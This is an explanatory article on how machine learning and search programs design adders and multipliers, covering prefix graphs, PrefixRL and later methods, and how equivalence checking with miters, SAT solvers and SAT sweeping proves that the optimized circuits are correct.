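# Arithmetic circuits and logic netlists optimized by machine learning and validated by equivalence checking

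## Netlists, area and delay, and how two circuits are proved equal

Digital chips do arithmetic with networks of logic gates, tiny devices that combine binary signals. For almost any operation, engineers know many networks that give the same answers but differ in size and speed. They have looked for better ones since the industry began, and machine learning systems and search programs are now used for this too. These programs have produced adders, multipliers and other circuits that are smaller or faster than earlier designs, and some of these circuits are now in commercial chips. A program that works by trial and error also produces wrong circuits, so every such system needs a way to establish that a new circuit computes exactly what the old one did. There is more than one way to do this, and the most general, equivalence checking, has been widely used in industry for over twenty years.

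### Gates, area and delay

A logic gate takes one or two input signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A netlist describes a circuit by listing its gates and the wires between them. Adders and multipliers are usually combinational circuits, meaning they have no memory and their outputs depend only on the current inputs.

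The example from here on is a full adder, a very small circuit that handles one column of a binary addition. It adds two bits, a and b, and the carry c from the column to the right, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry bit. The new carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. A common formula for it is ab OR c(a XOR b), where ab means a AND b. This is 1 when both a and b are 1, or when exactly one of them is 1 and c is 1.

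Replacing XOR with OR in the formula ab OR c(a XOR b) gives ab OR c(a OR b), which has the same output for every input. XOR and OR differ only when a = b = 1, and there the term ab already makes the output 1. Dropping ab as well leaves c(a OR b), which is smaller but wrong for one of the eight input combinations, a = b = 1 with c = 0. Dropping ab from the XOR version would make two combinations wrong, since c(a XOR b) is also 0 when all three inputs are 1. The table lists every signal involved.

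| a b c | p = ab | x = a XOR b | y = a OR b | q = cx | s = cy | r = p OR q (reference) | t = p OR s (XOR replaced by OR) | r XOR t | r XOR s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
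| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The column for r is the truth table of the carry, which lists the carry's output for every possible input. The signal s equals c(a OR b), so it is also the output of the wrong circuit.

Design tools mostly store circuits as and-inverter graphs (AIGs), which contain only two-input AND gates and inverters. These are enough to build any Boolean function, because x OR y equals NOT(NOT x AND NOT y), and XOR can be built from three AND gates and some inverters. Liu and Young (2025), in *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping*, attribute the AIG's popularity to its compactness and flexibility.

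Engineers judge a circuit chiefly by its area, the chip surface it takes up, and its delay, the time its slowest path needs. In an AIG, the number of AND gates approximates area, and the number of levels, the AND gates along the longest path from an input, approximates delay. Both estimates are rough because manufacturers build circuits from a library of ready-made cells, some of which perform an XOR in a single cell, and because long wires add delay. By this count, the carry with XOR takes five AND gates and four levels, while the version with OR takes four gates and three levels, so a designer who needs only the carry has no reason to keep the XOR.

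A full adder, however, must also compute the sum bit, a XOR b XOR c, which already requires a XOR b. The XOR version of the carry can reuse those gates, so the whole full adder takes seven AND gates and the carry is ready after four levels. With the OR version, the adder takes eight AND gates and the carry is ready after three levels, so neither design is better on both area and delay. The designs that no other design beats on both measures form the Pareto front. A researcher who claims a better adder usually claims to have moved this front, for example with a faster circuit at the same area or a smaller one at the same speed.

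Many circuits can compute the same function, partly because Boolean algebra has many identities and partly because a circuit can contain redundant parts. Liu and Young give the example xy′ + xy′z, where + means OR and ′ means NOT. It equals xy′, so the input z has no influence even though it is connected. In an AIG with three inputs and four AND gates, there are 12 ways to connect the first gate, 24 for the second, 40 for the third and 60 for the fourth, and the output may or may not be inverted, which gives 1,382,400 netlists. Three inputs allow only 2^8 = 256 different functions, so on average at least 5,400 of those netlists compute the same function. Many are the same circuit with its gates in a different order, and some contain a gate whose output is unused, but the ratio grows without limit as gates are added.

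Logic synthesis is the stage of chip design in which a program turns a description of a function into gates, then restructures the gates without changing the function. The description is usually register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as Verilog, which specifies what a circuit computes without naming every gate. Most academic work on the subject uses ABC, an open-source system from Berkeley that contains both synthesis programs and equivalence checkers.

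### Three grounds for accepting a circuit

A new circuit normally has to be compared with a reference circuit, the trusted circuit or function that it must match. Confining the search to correct circuits makes this comparison unnecessary. For example, if a program starts from the usual carry formula and can apply only proven identities, such as the exchange of XOR for OR beside the term ab, every circuit it reaches computes the carry. Researchers call such a search correct by construction. Someone must still prove the identities, programmers must implement them without mistakes, and the search cannot find good circuits that the identities do not lead to.

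Trying every input is simpler and makes no assumption about where the circuit came from. For the carry, this means checking all eight rows of its truth table, and a computer can check many rows at once. Liu and Young write each signal as a string of bits, one per row, so the inputs a, b and c become 10101010, 11001100 and 11110000. A single bitwise AND of the first two gives the whole column for ab. Continuing through the gates gives 11101000 for both the reference and the OR version, and 11100000 for the version without ab. The last string differs in one bit, which corresponds to the input a = b = 1, c = 0. A function with 16 inputs has 65,536 rows, which fill 1,024 machine words of 64 bits, so a thousand-gate circuit needs about a million instructions.

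Each additional input doubles the work of an exhaustive check. *FastLEC* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports times for exhaustive checks on pairs of multipliers, which are known to be hard for other methods. With 16 inputs (two 8-bit numbers), a check took less than a hundredth of a second. With 32 inputs, it took 229 seconds on a single processor thread and about two seconds on a graphics processor. With 40 inputs, the graphics processor took 984 seconds. A 64-bit adder has 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion pairs every second would need more than ten trillion years to check them all.

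Random testing cannot show that two large circuits are equal. A circuit could agree with a 64-bit adder on every input pair but one, and a billion random tests would almost certainly miss the difference. For large circuits that come from an unrestricted search, the remaining option is proof, which covers all the inputs without checking each one.

### The miter and the SAT solver

Combinational equivalence checking either proves that two circuits without memory give the same outputs for every input or finds an input where they differ. Engineers use it mainly to confirm that a synthesized circuit still matches its trusted original, called the golden model. In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) count it among the oldest and most successful industrial uses of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish properties of hardware and software.

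The usual construction, which Brand introduced in 1993, joins the two circuits into one, called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and an OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when at least one pair differs. The circuits are equal if no input makes the miter output 1. Building the miter requires knowing which input of one circuit corresponds to which input of the other. The tool in *EquivFusion* (2026) compares the number, names and types of the two circuits' connections, binds them by name, and stops with an error if anything fails to match.

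For the carry, the miter of the reference and the OR version is r XOR t, and the miter of the reference and the version without ab is r XOR s. The last two columns of the table show that r XOR t is 0 in every row and r XOR s is 1 in one row. For circuits with too many inputs to tabulate, the checker passes the miter to a SAT solver, a program that either finds an assignment that makes a logical formula true or shows that none exists.

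Solvers take a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables, and a solution must satisfy every clause. A circuit is translated one gate at a time. The gate p = ab becomes three clauses: (NOT p OR a), (NOT p OR b), and (p OR NOT a OR NOT b). An OR gate also becomes three clauses, and an XOR gate becomes four. If every signal is a variable and each half has its own copy of ab, the first carry miter has 12 variables and 30 clauses. The last clause contains only the miter output, so any solution must make the two circuits disagree. *Clausal Congruence Closure* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) shows a seven-gate miter in this form.

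The solver now tries to make r and t differ. It first sets r = 1 and t = 0. Since t is an OR, both ab and s must be 0. Since r is 1 and ab is 0, q must be 1, which forces c = 1 and a XOR b = 1. But then a OR b is also 1, so s is 1, a contradiction. The solver records the failure as a new clause, so it never repeats the attempt, and tries r = 0 and t = 1. Now ab and q are 0, so s must be 1, which forces c = 1 and a OR b = 1. Since c = 1 and q = 0, a XOR b must be 0, so a and b are equal, and since at least one is 1, both are. That makes ab = 1, a contradiction. Both cases fail, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the two carry circuits are equal.

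On the second miter, the solver sets r = 1 and s = 0 and tries ab = 1. This makes a OR b = 1, which together with s = 0 forces c = 0. Every clause holds, so the solver returns "satisfiable" with the assignment a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. This assignment is a counterexample, an input on which the proposed circuit and the reference differ.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both circuits on it and seeing that the outputs differ, but accepting an "unsatisfiable" verdict means trusting that the solver missed no counterexample, unless it also writes a machine-readable proof that a second program can check. A check may also end without a verdict. Several specialised checkers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) return "unknown" when they reach an unsupported case or exhaust a bounded search.

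An equivalence checker can run out of time because, as Liu and Young note, equivalence checking is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "no" always has a short certificate, which here is one counterexample. "Complete" means that every other question in the class can be translated into an equivalence check without growing much, so a method that was fast on every pair of circuits would be fast on all those questions. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Solving times can rise steeply even for small multipliers. Zhang and colleagues report that a SAT solver took 0.45 seconds on multiplier miters at 8 bits, 23 seconds at 10 bits and 435 seconds at 12, and they list no time for 13. Liu and Young point out that programs for other chip design tasks, such as reducing area, can settle for a good approximate answer in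 reasonable time, but an equivalence checker has to be exact.

### SAT sweeping

Equivalence checking can still be fast in ordinary cases, despite its worst case. SAT sweeping exploits this by finding and merging equal internal signals, working from inputs to outputs until it proves the circuits equivalent. *FRAIG-BMC* (2025) and *ReVEAL* (2025) both outline this procedure, and the first carry miter is just large enough to illustrate it.

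The program first simulates the miter on random inputs and records the value of every signal. Suppose it draws 001, 010, 011 and 101 as values of a, b and c. In all four rows of the table, ab is 0 in both halves. The signals x and y agree each time, and so do q, s, r and t. Signals with identical records become candidates for equality. A single differing value proves two signals different, so simulation eliminates most pairs with very little computation, but identical records do not prove that two signals are equal.

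The proofs then start near the inputs. The signal ab has been 0 in every simulation so far, so the program uses the solver to check whether it can be 1, and the solver returns the counterexample 110. The program simulates this input too. On 110, x is 0 and y is 1, so they are no longer candidates for equivalence. Also, r and t are 1 while q and s are 0, so the group of four splits into two pairs. The two copies of ab are gates of the same kind with the same inputs, so the program merges them without using the solver, a step known as structural hashing. The solver then finds that q and s differ on 111. It finds no input on which r and t differ, so the program merges them. The XOR at the end of the miter now has the same signal on both inputs, so its output is always 0. The circuits are therefore equal, even though the corresponding internal signals x and y differ, as do q and s.

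This method is elaborate for a table of eight rows, but it saves a great deal of work on larger circuits. For example, a 64-bit adder built from 64 full adders, each passing its carry to the next, can be compared with a copy that uses OR instead of XOR in every stage's carry formula. Sweeping starts at the lowest column, proves the two carries equal and merges them. The merged carry is then an input c to the next column, which needs only the same eight-row check. Sixty-four of these checks, 512 rows in all, prove every pair of carries equal, and the sum bits then match gate for gate. Checking the adders by enumeration would require 2^128 input pairs.

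Shared structure therefore makes the check fast, because a large proof splits into smaller ones wherever the two circuits contain an equal signal. Liu and Young call a set of intermediate signals through which every path to a given point must pass a cut, and they compare two signals as functions of a common cut instead of the original inputs. If the functions match, the signals are equal. The signals may still be equal when the functions differ, because the cut values on which they differ may never occur together. For example, in the carry, the signals p = ab and q = c(a XOR b) are never both 1, so p XOR q always equals p OR q, but as functions of p and q alone they differ at p = q = 1. The checker then has to try another cut, go back further towards the inputs, or leave the pair to a solver.

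Biere and colleagues measured how well sweeping works on changed circuits. They took 341 circuits from a 2012 hardware verification competition and built two miters from each, one pairing the circuit with an exact copy and the other pairing it with a version optimized by ABC. Within 5,000 seconds per miter, ABC's own sweeping program proved all 341 exact copies and 335 of the optimized pairs. On 324 circuits from the 2020 competition, it proved all the copies and 320 of the optimized pairs. These rates are high, but the optimization was a single ABC command, so the two circuits in each pair probably still shared much of their structure.

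Even identical circuits can be hard to prove equal when the solver receives only clauses, without the gates and their order. In a demonstration by Biere and colleagues, the solver Kissat took 107 seconds on the miter of a circuit and its copy with structure recovery turned off, 16 seconds with sweeping on, and 0.02 seconds with both sweeping and a clause-level form of structural hashing.

Optimization makes equivalence checking harder. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) attributes this to aggressive synthesis, which breaks up the matching points between two circuits but leaves the XOR-dense regions that are hardest for solvers. Heavily optimized multipliers have both problems and are the field's standard hard instances.

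Some recent progress comes from replacing SAT in the small proofs. The earliest sweeping programs used binary decision diagrams, which represent a function as a graph of successive decisions on its inputs, but the diagrams grew too large for memory and SAT replaced them. Liu and Young went back to trying every combination of input values, using a graphics processor, but only over small cuts or over whole input sets when these are small enough. Their program alone proved four of nine large test cases, one of them 88 times as fast as ABC's checker. The other five still needed ABC's SAT-based checker, and the two programs together were on average 4.9 times as fast as ABC alone. The approach helps most where many signals depend on few others.

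The latest work on sweeping concerns large parallel machines. Sweeping is hard to divide among processors because each proof benefits from the merges before it. The 2024 method of Biere and colleagues is serial but suggests a way to divide the work. For each variable it takes the clauses within two or three steps, up to 8,192 variables and 32,768 clauses, sweeps that piece with a small solver embedded in the main one, and writes the equalities back into the whole formula. Working in pieces can miss equalities but cannot produce false ones, because an equality that follows from some of the clauses follows from all of them. *Parallel SAT Sweeping on CNFs* (Rigi-Luperti, Biere and Schreiber, 2026), presented in September at the FMCAD conference on formal methods in Graz, describes a parallel version that works on lists of clauses, known as conjunctive normal form (CNF). According to SAtRes'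 *FMCAD'26* (2026), an announcement from Schreiber's research group, the method scales to hundreds of cores and serves as a first stage for an existing massively parallel SAT solver. The announcement gives no figure for the speed-up, only the word "substantially". More cores do not remove the worst case, but they widen the range of circuits that a checker can finish in practical time.

Some equivalence checkers also use machine learning. Zhang and colleagues' FastLEC checks circuits with SAT solving, exhaustive simulation and decision diagrams. A model trained on some 7,900 small miters predicts how long SAT solving and decision diagrams would take on each new proof, and the program divides its processors accordingly. All three engines give only correct verdicts, so a bad prediction wastes time but cannot make the program accept a wrong circuit.

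Circuit designers can likewise separate the program that proposes a circuit from the procedure that accepts it. An untrusted optimizer is a program whose proposals engineers use only with a separate guarantee of correctness. The program may be a neural network, a random search or a language model. The guarantee may be a search space that contains only correct circuits, a full truth table, or an equivalence proof. If an optimizer dropped the term ab from a full adder's carry, an equivalence check would reject the circuit and return the input 1, 1, 0, for which the carry is wrong.

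## Adders designed by reinforcement learning at NVIDIA

The previous section's chain of full adders, a ripple-carry adder, is small but slow, because in a 64-bit addition the carry may have to pass through every column. Since 1960 engineers have published circuits that use extra gates to compute the carries in parallel. Many of these are prefix adders, a family that ranges from small and slow designs to large and fast ones. In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network at the chip maker NVIDIA to search this family, and later work on machine-designed adders builds on their method. The network needs no knowledge of arithmetic, because every design it can reach is a correct adder.

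### Generate, propagate and the prefix graph

Columns are numbered from 0 on the right, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two bits in column i. The column generates a carry when both bits are 1, whatever carry cᵢ₋₁ arrives from the right, so gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ. It propagates a carry when exactly one bit is 1, because its carry out then equals cᵢ₋₁, so pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ. The carry out is cᵢ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ₋₁), which is the full adder's carry formula in new notation, and the sum bit is pᵢ XOR cᵢ₋₁.

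A block of neighbouring columns has the same two signals. Write i:j for the block from column j up to column i, and (G, P) for its generate and propagate signals. If (G′, P′) belongs to one block and (G″, P″) to the block directly on its right, the joint block has

(G′, P′) ∘ (G″, P″) = (G′ OR P′G″, P′P″).

The joint block generates a carry when its upper part does, or when its lower part does and the upper part propagates it. It propagates a carry when both parts do. No carry enters column 0, so the carry out of column i is the G of block i:0. An adder therefore needs block i:0 for every i, and the designer chooses how to build these blocks from smaller ones.

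The designer has this freedom because the operator ∘ is associative. Three adjacent blocks give (G₁ OR P₁G₂ OR P₁P₂G₃, P₁P₂P₃) whichever pair the circuit joins first, but different groupings use different numbers of operators and finish at different times. A prefix graph represents one grouping. Each node stands for a block, and each operator node computes its block's (G, P) from two earlier nodes. The table shows such a graph for 4-bit numbers, with the (G, P) values for the addition 1011 + 0110 (11 + 6).

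| | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 1 | Column 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3:3 → (0, 1) | 2:2 → (0, 1) | 1:1 → (1, 0) | 0:0 → (0, 1) |
| Level 1 | 3:2 = 3:3 ∘ 2:2 → (0, 1) | | 1:0 = 1:1 ∘ 0:0 → (1, 0) | |
| Level 2 | 3:0 = 3:2 ∘ 1:0 → (1, 0) | 2:0 = 2:2 ∘ 1:0 → (1, 0) | | |

The carries out of columns 0 to 3 are the G values of 0:0, 1:0, 2:0 and 3:0, which are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Combining them with the propagate bits gives 10001, or 17. This graph has four operator nodes and two levels. A ripple-carry adder leaves out 3:2 and computes 3:0 as 3:3 ∘ 2:0, so it has three operator nodes and three levels. Both differences grow with the width of the numbers. At 64 bits, a ripple-carry adder has 63 operator nodes on 63 levels, while a design that Sklansky published in 1960 has 192 on six.

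### Why every legal graph adds correctly

Roy and colleagues call a graph for N-bit numbers legal if it contains every input node i:i and every output node i:0, and if every non-input node i:j has exactly one upper parent i:k and one lower parent k−1:j, with i ≥ k > j. The two parents then cover the node's columns without a gap or an overlap.

Induction on the number of columns a node covers shows that these conditions are enough. The claim is that for every node i:j with output (G, P), the carry out of column i equals G OR Pc, where c is the carry into column j. For an input node, this is the full adder's carry formula. For an operator node, assume the claim holds for all nodes that cover fewer columns, including both its parents. The carry into column k is the carry out of column k−1, which is G″ OR P″c by the claim for the lower parent. The claim for the upper parent then gives the carry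 out of column i as G′ OR P′(G″ OR P″c), which equals (G′ OR P′G″) OR (P′P″)c. The two bracketed terms are the operator's outputs, so the claim holds for this node and, by induction, for every node in the graph. An output node i:0 starts at column 0, where c = 0, so its G is the carry out of column i, and the sum bits follow.

The argument does not depend on the k at which a node splits its block, so it covers every legal graph at every width, with no need to test any inputs.

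### The search

PrefixRL stores a graph as an N × N grid of cells. A node's row gives the highest column it covers, and its position in the row gives the lowest. Input nodes fill the diagonal and output nodes fill the first position of every row. Each of the (N−1)(N−2)/2 cells between them may or may not hold a node. There are 3 such cells for 4 bits, 465 for 32 bits and 1,953 for 64 bits. The 32-bit grid therefore has 2^465 possible combinations, about 10^140, though some are illegal.

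The grid does not record a node's parents, so the program derives them by a fixed rule. The upper parent of i:j is the node i:k in the same row with the smallest k greater than j, and the lower parent is k−1:j. An upper parent always exists because the row contains at least the input node i:i, so a graph is illegal only if a lower parent is missing.

A move adds or deletes one node in a free cell. After each move, a legalization step inserts any missing lower parents, working from the highest row to the lowest. One pass is enough because a node's lower parent is always in a lower row. For example, if the program starts from the 4-bit ripple-carry graph and adds 3:1, the upper parent is 3:3 and the lower parent is 2:1, which does not exist, so legalization inserts it. The new graph adds correctly but is a poor design, because it has five operator nodes, two more than ripple carry, and still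 has three levels. Adding 3:2 instead needs no repair and produces the graph in the table. The program forbids deleting a node that is another node's lower parent, since legalization would put it back.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error, with a numerical reward after each move. PrefixRL calculates the reward from a real synthesis run. A generator turns the graph into a netlist of cells from Nangate45, an open library for a 45-nanometre process, and the open-source tool OpenPhySyn resizes and copies gates, inserts buffers and swaps pins until the circuit meets a required delay. PrefixRL repeats this for four delay targets and interpolates a curve of area against delay. It then compares the old and new circuits' curves and gives the agent two numbers, the reduction in area and the reduction in delay.

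The agent estimates the value of each possible move as the sum of the rewards expected to follow it, with each step counting 0.75 times as much as the one before. A neural network called a deep Q-network makes these estimates. Its input is the grid, along with each node's level and fanout, the number of other nodes that use its output. For each cell, it outputs the expected gain in area and in delay from adding or deleting a node there. Training uses a second copy of the network, updated less often. One copy picks the next move and the other scores it, a method called double Q-learning, because a single network that does both tends to overestimate these values.

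Roy and colleagues kept area and delay as two separate estimates and combined them, with fixed weights, only when the agent chose a move. This is the "scalarized" part of their algorithm. An agent that received only the total improvement would struggle to learn from it, because the same total can come from saving area or reducing delay, and the graphs that produce the two look very different. The team trained agents with 15 different weightings between area and delay. Each specialised in one part of the trade-off, and together their designs form a Pareto front. Each training episode began from either the ripple-carry graph, which has the fewest nodes, or the Sklansky graph, which has the fewest levels.

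Synthesis took most of the computing time. Synthesizing one 64-bit graph at its four delay targets took about 36 seconds, and training at that width took 5 × 10^5 moves. Roy and colleagues ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel, stored the results in case the agent returned to a graph, and finished in about five days. They estimate that a single-threaded version would have taken about 44 days.

### From a correct graph to a correct circuit

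Roy and colleagues report no separate equivalence check on the finished adders. The induction covers only the graphs, so whether a netlist is correct also depends on the legalization code, the netlist generator and the synthesis tool.

The generator has the most room for mistakes. Inverting gates need fewer transistors than AND and OR gates, so the generator alternates between two kinds of cell. One computes NOT(G′ OR P′G″). The other takes inverted inputs and returns G′ OR P′G″ uninverted. When one parent's signals are inverted and the other's are not, the generator has to insert an inverter, and omitting it would turn a valid graph into a circuit that adds incorrectly. OpenPhySyn's changes should preserve the logic, provided the tool has no bugs.

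An equivalence check against a ripple-carry adder would catch a mistake at any of these stages. The check should be quick, because SAT sweeping can merge the two adders' carries column by column.

### Results, and a misleading measure

At 32 bits, the PrefixRL adders used less area at every delay than all the earlier designs that Roy and colleagues tested, including the classic Sklansky, Kogge-Stone and Brent-Kung adders and adders from two earlier search programs. The saving was between 2 and 8 percentage points over most of the range of delays and reached its maximum of 16.0% at 0.293 nanoseconds. Compared with the classic designs and 1,100 adders from an earlier machine learning project, the 64-bit adders used 12 to 20 percentage points less area in the middle of the range and 30.2% less at 0.347 nanoseconds. Both maximum savings came at the fast end of the range, where making an adder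 faster takes the most extra area.

The agents had trained with open-source tools and a cell library that a chip company would not use. Roy and colleagues therefore synthesized seven of the best adders with a commercial tool and an industrial 8-nanometre library, at 12 delay targets. The PrefixRL adders were smaller and faster than the Sklansky adder and the commercial tool's own adders at every target except the lowest delay. This is good evidence that the designs carry over from one process to another, though the gains in the open-source setting had been largest at low delays, where the exception occurred.

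In the same paper, Roy and colleagues trained a second set of 32-bit agents on a simple formula instead of synthesis results. The formula gives each operator node an area of 1 and a delay of 1 plus half its fanout. By this measure, the 4-bit graph in the table has a delay of 3 units, against 4 for ripple carry. Earlier researchers had used the formula to search for adders by simulated annealing (random changes that the program accepts less and less freely). The agents beat every published annealing result on the formula, with 11.7% less area at the lowest delay.

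Roy and colleagues then ran physical synthesis on the adders that had scored best under the formula, and those adders lost their lead. The Sklansky adder and the adders from an older pruned search, which had both scored worse under the formula, reached lower delays with less area. The best adders still came from the agents trained on synthesis results. A plausible explanation is that the formula adds a fixed penalty for high fanout, while a synthesis tool can often remove much of that penalty with a larger gate or a buffer. The agents trained on the formula used the same optimizer and search space as those trained on synthesis results, but they produced worse circuits because they had optimized an approximation of area and delay. Every adder in this experiment came from a legal graph, so the choice of measure could affect only area and delay.

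### In the Hopper GPU

NVIDIA put the method to commercial use. *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an undated post on NVIDIA's technical blog, states that the company's Hopper family of graphics processors contains "nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits". TechPowerUp (2022), a hardware news site, reported on the post on 11 July 2022. An instance is one placed copy of a circuit, so 13,000 instances may come from a much smaller number of designs. The figure is NVIDIA's own, and the post gives neither the number of designs nor the area they save on the whole chip. An undated DeepLearning.AI article, *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, lists arithmetic circuits among five stages of chip design at which the company applies AI.

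The post also reports a 64-bit adder with 25% less area than a commercial tool's adder at the same delay. According to the post, training at 64 bits took over 32,000 GPU hours, with 256 CPUs for each GPU. The paper's run appears to have used much less, about 1,700 GPU hours (14 GPUs for five days). Fifteen such runs, one for each weighting, would take about 25,000 GPU hours, so the post's figure may cover a whole family of agents. A company that manufactures the adder in large numbers can recover this expense, but a designer who needs one adder for one product probably cannot. Later researchers have mostly tried to find good adders with fewer synthesis runs.

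### Learned adders since 2024

Some of the same NVIDIA researchers moved away from reinforcement learning in *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024). *CircuitVAE* trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a grid into a list of numbers and rebuilds a grid from the list. A third network predicts the circuit's cost from the same numbers. Because the numbers vary continuously, the program can adjust them in small steps that lower the predicted cost, then rebuild a grid. It inserts missing parents as PrefixRL does, measures the real cost by synthesis and retrains on the result.

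The cost predictor is another stand-in, and it failed in a similar way. An unconstrained search drifted far from the circuits in the training data, to regions where the predicted cost was low but the true cost was high. Song and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the training data, which kept the predictions useful.

They compared the method with PrefixRL and with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines good designs without a neural network. The table gives the best 64-bit adder that each method found within 70,000 synthesis runs, as the median of five attempts.

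| Weight on delay | CircuitVAE | Genetic algorithm | PrefixRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 449 µm², 0.465 ns | 463 µm², 0.480 ns | 471 µm², 0.473 ns |
| 0.66 | 572 µm², 0.360 ns | 598 µm², 0.363 ns | 650 µm², 0.368 ns |
| 0.95 | 860 µm², 0.333 ns | 868 µm², 0.334 ns | 801 µm², 0.347 ns |

CircuitVAE had the lowest combined cost in all three rows, and PrefixRL typically needed more than twice as many synthesis runs to match it. The genetic algorithm also beat PrefixRL on combined cost in every row. The budget was about a seventh of the 5 × 10^5 moves in the original PrefixRL run, so the comparison shows which method is most efficient with limited computing and leaves open which would win with unlimited computing. Song and colleagues also designed 31-bit adders for a real 8-nanometre circuit, using signal timings from the surrounding logic. These adders beat both the commercial tool's adders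 and the standard human designs on area and delay.

In *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* (NeurIPS 2024), Lai, Liu and colleagues kept PrefixRL's moves and legalization step but replaced the Q-network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of move sequences and spends more time on the branches that have scored well. They ranked candidates with a quick synthesis that skipped routing, and ran only the best few through the full process. They report up to 26% less delay and up to 30% less area than PrefixRL.

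A search can also avoid repairs altogether. In *PrefixGPT*, Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to write a prefix graph row by row as a sequence of grid positions. Before each step, a mask sets the probability of every illegal position to zero. In the 4-bit example, suppose the model has just written 3:3. The next node takes 3:3 as its upper parent, so its lower parent must lie in row 2, which contains only 2:2 and 2:0. The model can therefore write only 3:2 or 3:0. Both parents of every new node already exist, so each finished graph is legal and the induction applies to it.

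Ding and colleagues first trained the model on a million random legal graphs, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce the product of area and delay. They report a best design with a product 7.7% lower than that of earlier methods. They also found that PrefixRL and the tree search depend heavily on the adder they start from, and sometimes find nothing useful from a random start. Their own model keeps PrefixRL's fixed rule for choosing the upper parent, which they acknowledge sacrifices some optimality. Because of this rule, Roy and colleagues' description of their design space as unrestricted is a slight overstatement.

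General language models have had more trouble. *PrefixLLM* (2024) has a language model write prefix circuits as text. When Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce it in *PrefixAgent*, the model kept returning ripple-carry adders or copies of its starting design, and it produced no valid new graphs beyond 16 bits. *PrefixAgent* gives the language model a smaller task. The model first chooses how to group the columns for the topmost carry, which cuts the number of candidates at 16 bits from about 10^48 to about 10^6. Ordinary software then completes the graph, and the model selects nodes to speed up while external tools make the changes.

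Zuo and colleagues used ABC to check every adder's netlist for equivalence, a check that Roy and colleagues do not report. They also tested whether the graph was legal after each change in the second phase.

PrefixAgent produced the smallest adder in seven of eight test cases. At 64 bits it used up to 11.3% less area than the best competitor, and over all widths it ran more than ten times as fast as the search methods. But Zuo and colleagues used their own reimplementations of PrefixRL and CircuitVAE, and they limited each learning-based competitor to 5,000 samples per delay target, a hundredth of the number of moves in the original 64-bit PrefixRL run. They also describe that run as taking several weeks, while Roy and colleagues report about five days. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the original PrefixRL would perform with a full training run.

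Zuo and colleagues also compared PrefixAgent with a commercial synthesis tool, a test that does not depend on reimplemented versions of competing methods. In a 32-nanometre process, PrefixAgent's adders were between 3% and 6% smaller than the tool's at nearly the same delay. The researchers then placed their adders in an array of 256 multiply-and-add units, a structure used in AI accelerators. With the commercial tools, the area of the whole array fell by 2.4% for 8-bit numbers and 1.6% for 16-bit numbers. Each unit also contains a compressor tree, the part of a multiplier that reduces many rows of bits to two, which PrefixAgent leaves unchanged.

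## Multipliers designed by learning and search

*DOMAC* (Xue, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the compressor tree, which PrefixAgent leaves unchanged, accounts for more than half of a multiplier's delay and area. Several learning and search programs now design these trees, and a conservation law guarantees that every well-formed tree multiplies correctly.

### The three parts of a multiplier

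Like long multiplication on paper, a multiplier circuit adds shifted copies of one number. For N-bit numbers a and b, N² AND gates compute the partial products aᵢbⱼ, each of which belongs to column i + j, where a 1 is worth 2^(i+j). Many designs instead use Booth encoding, which recodes one operand to leave about half as many rows of partial products. A compressor tree reduces the columns until none holds more than two bits. A final adder, often a prefix adder like those in the previous section, then adds the two remaining rows.

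A 4 × 4 multiplier has 16 partial products, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits in columns 0 to 6. The tree consists of full adders, which take three bits from a column, and half adders, which take two. Both leave a sum bit in the same column and send a carry to the next column on the left. The table shows how one possible tree reduces the partial products of 1011 × 1101 (11 × 13).

| Column | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
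|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial products | 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 | 1 |
| After stage 1 | 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 0 | 1 |
| After stage 2 | 1 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 0 | 1 |

Stage 1 places a full adder in each of columns 2, 3 and 4. The one in column 3 adds the bits 1, 0 and 1, which gives a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1 into column 4. Column 3's fourth bit passes unchanged to stage 2. Stage 2 places full adders in columns 3 and 5 and a half adder in column 4. The remaining two rows are 1101111 and 0100000 (111 and 32 in decimal), and the final adder sums them to 143.

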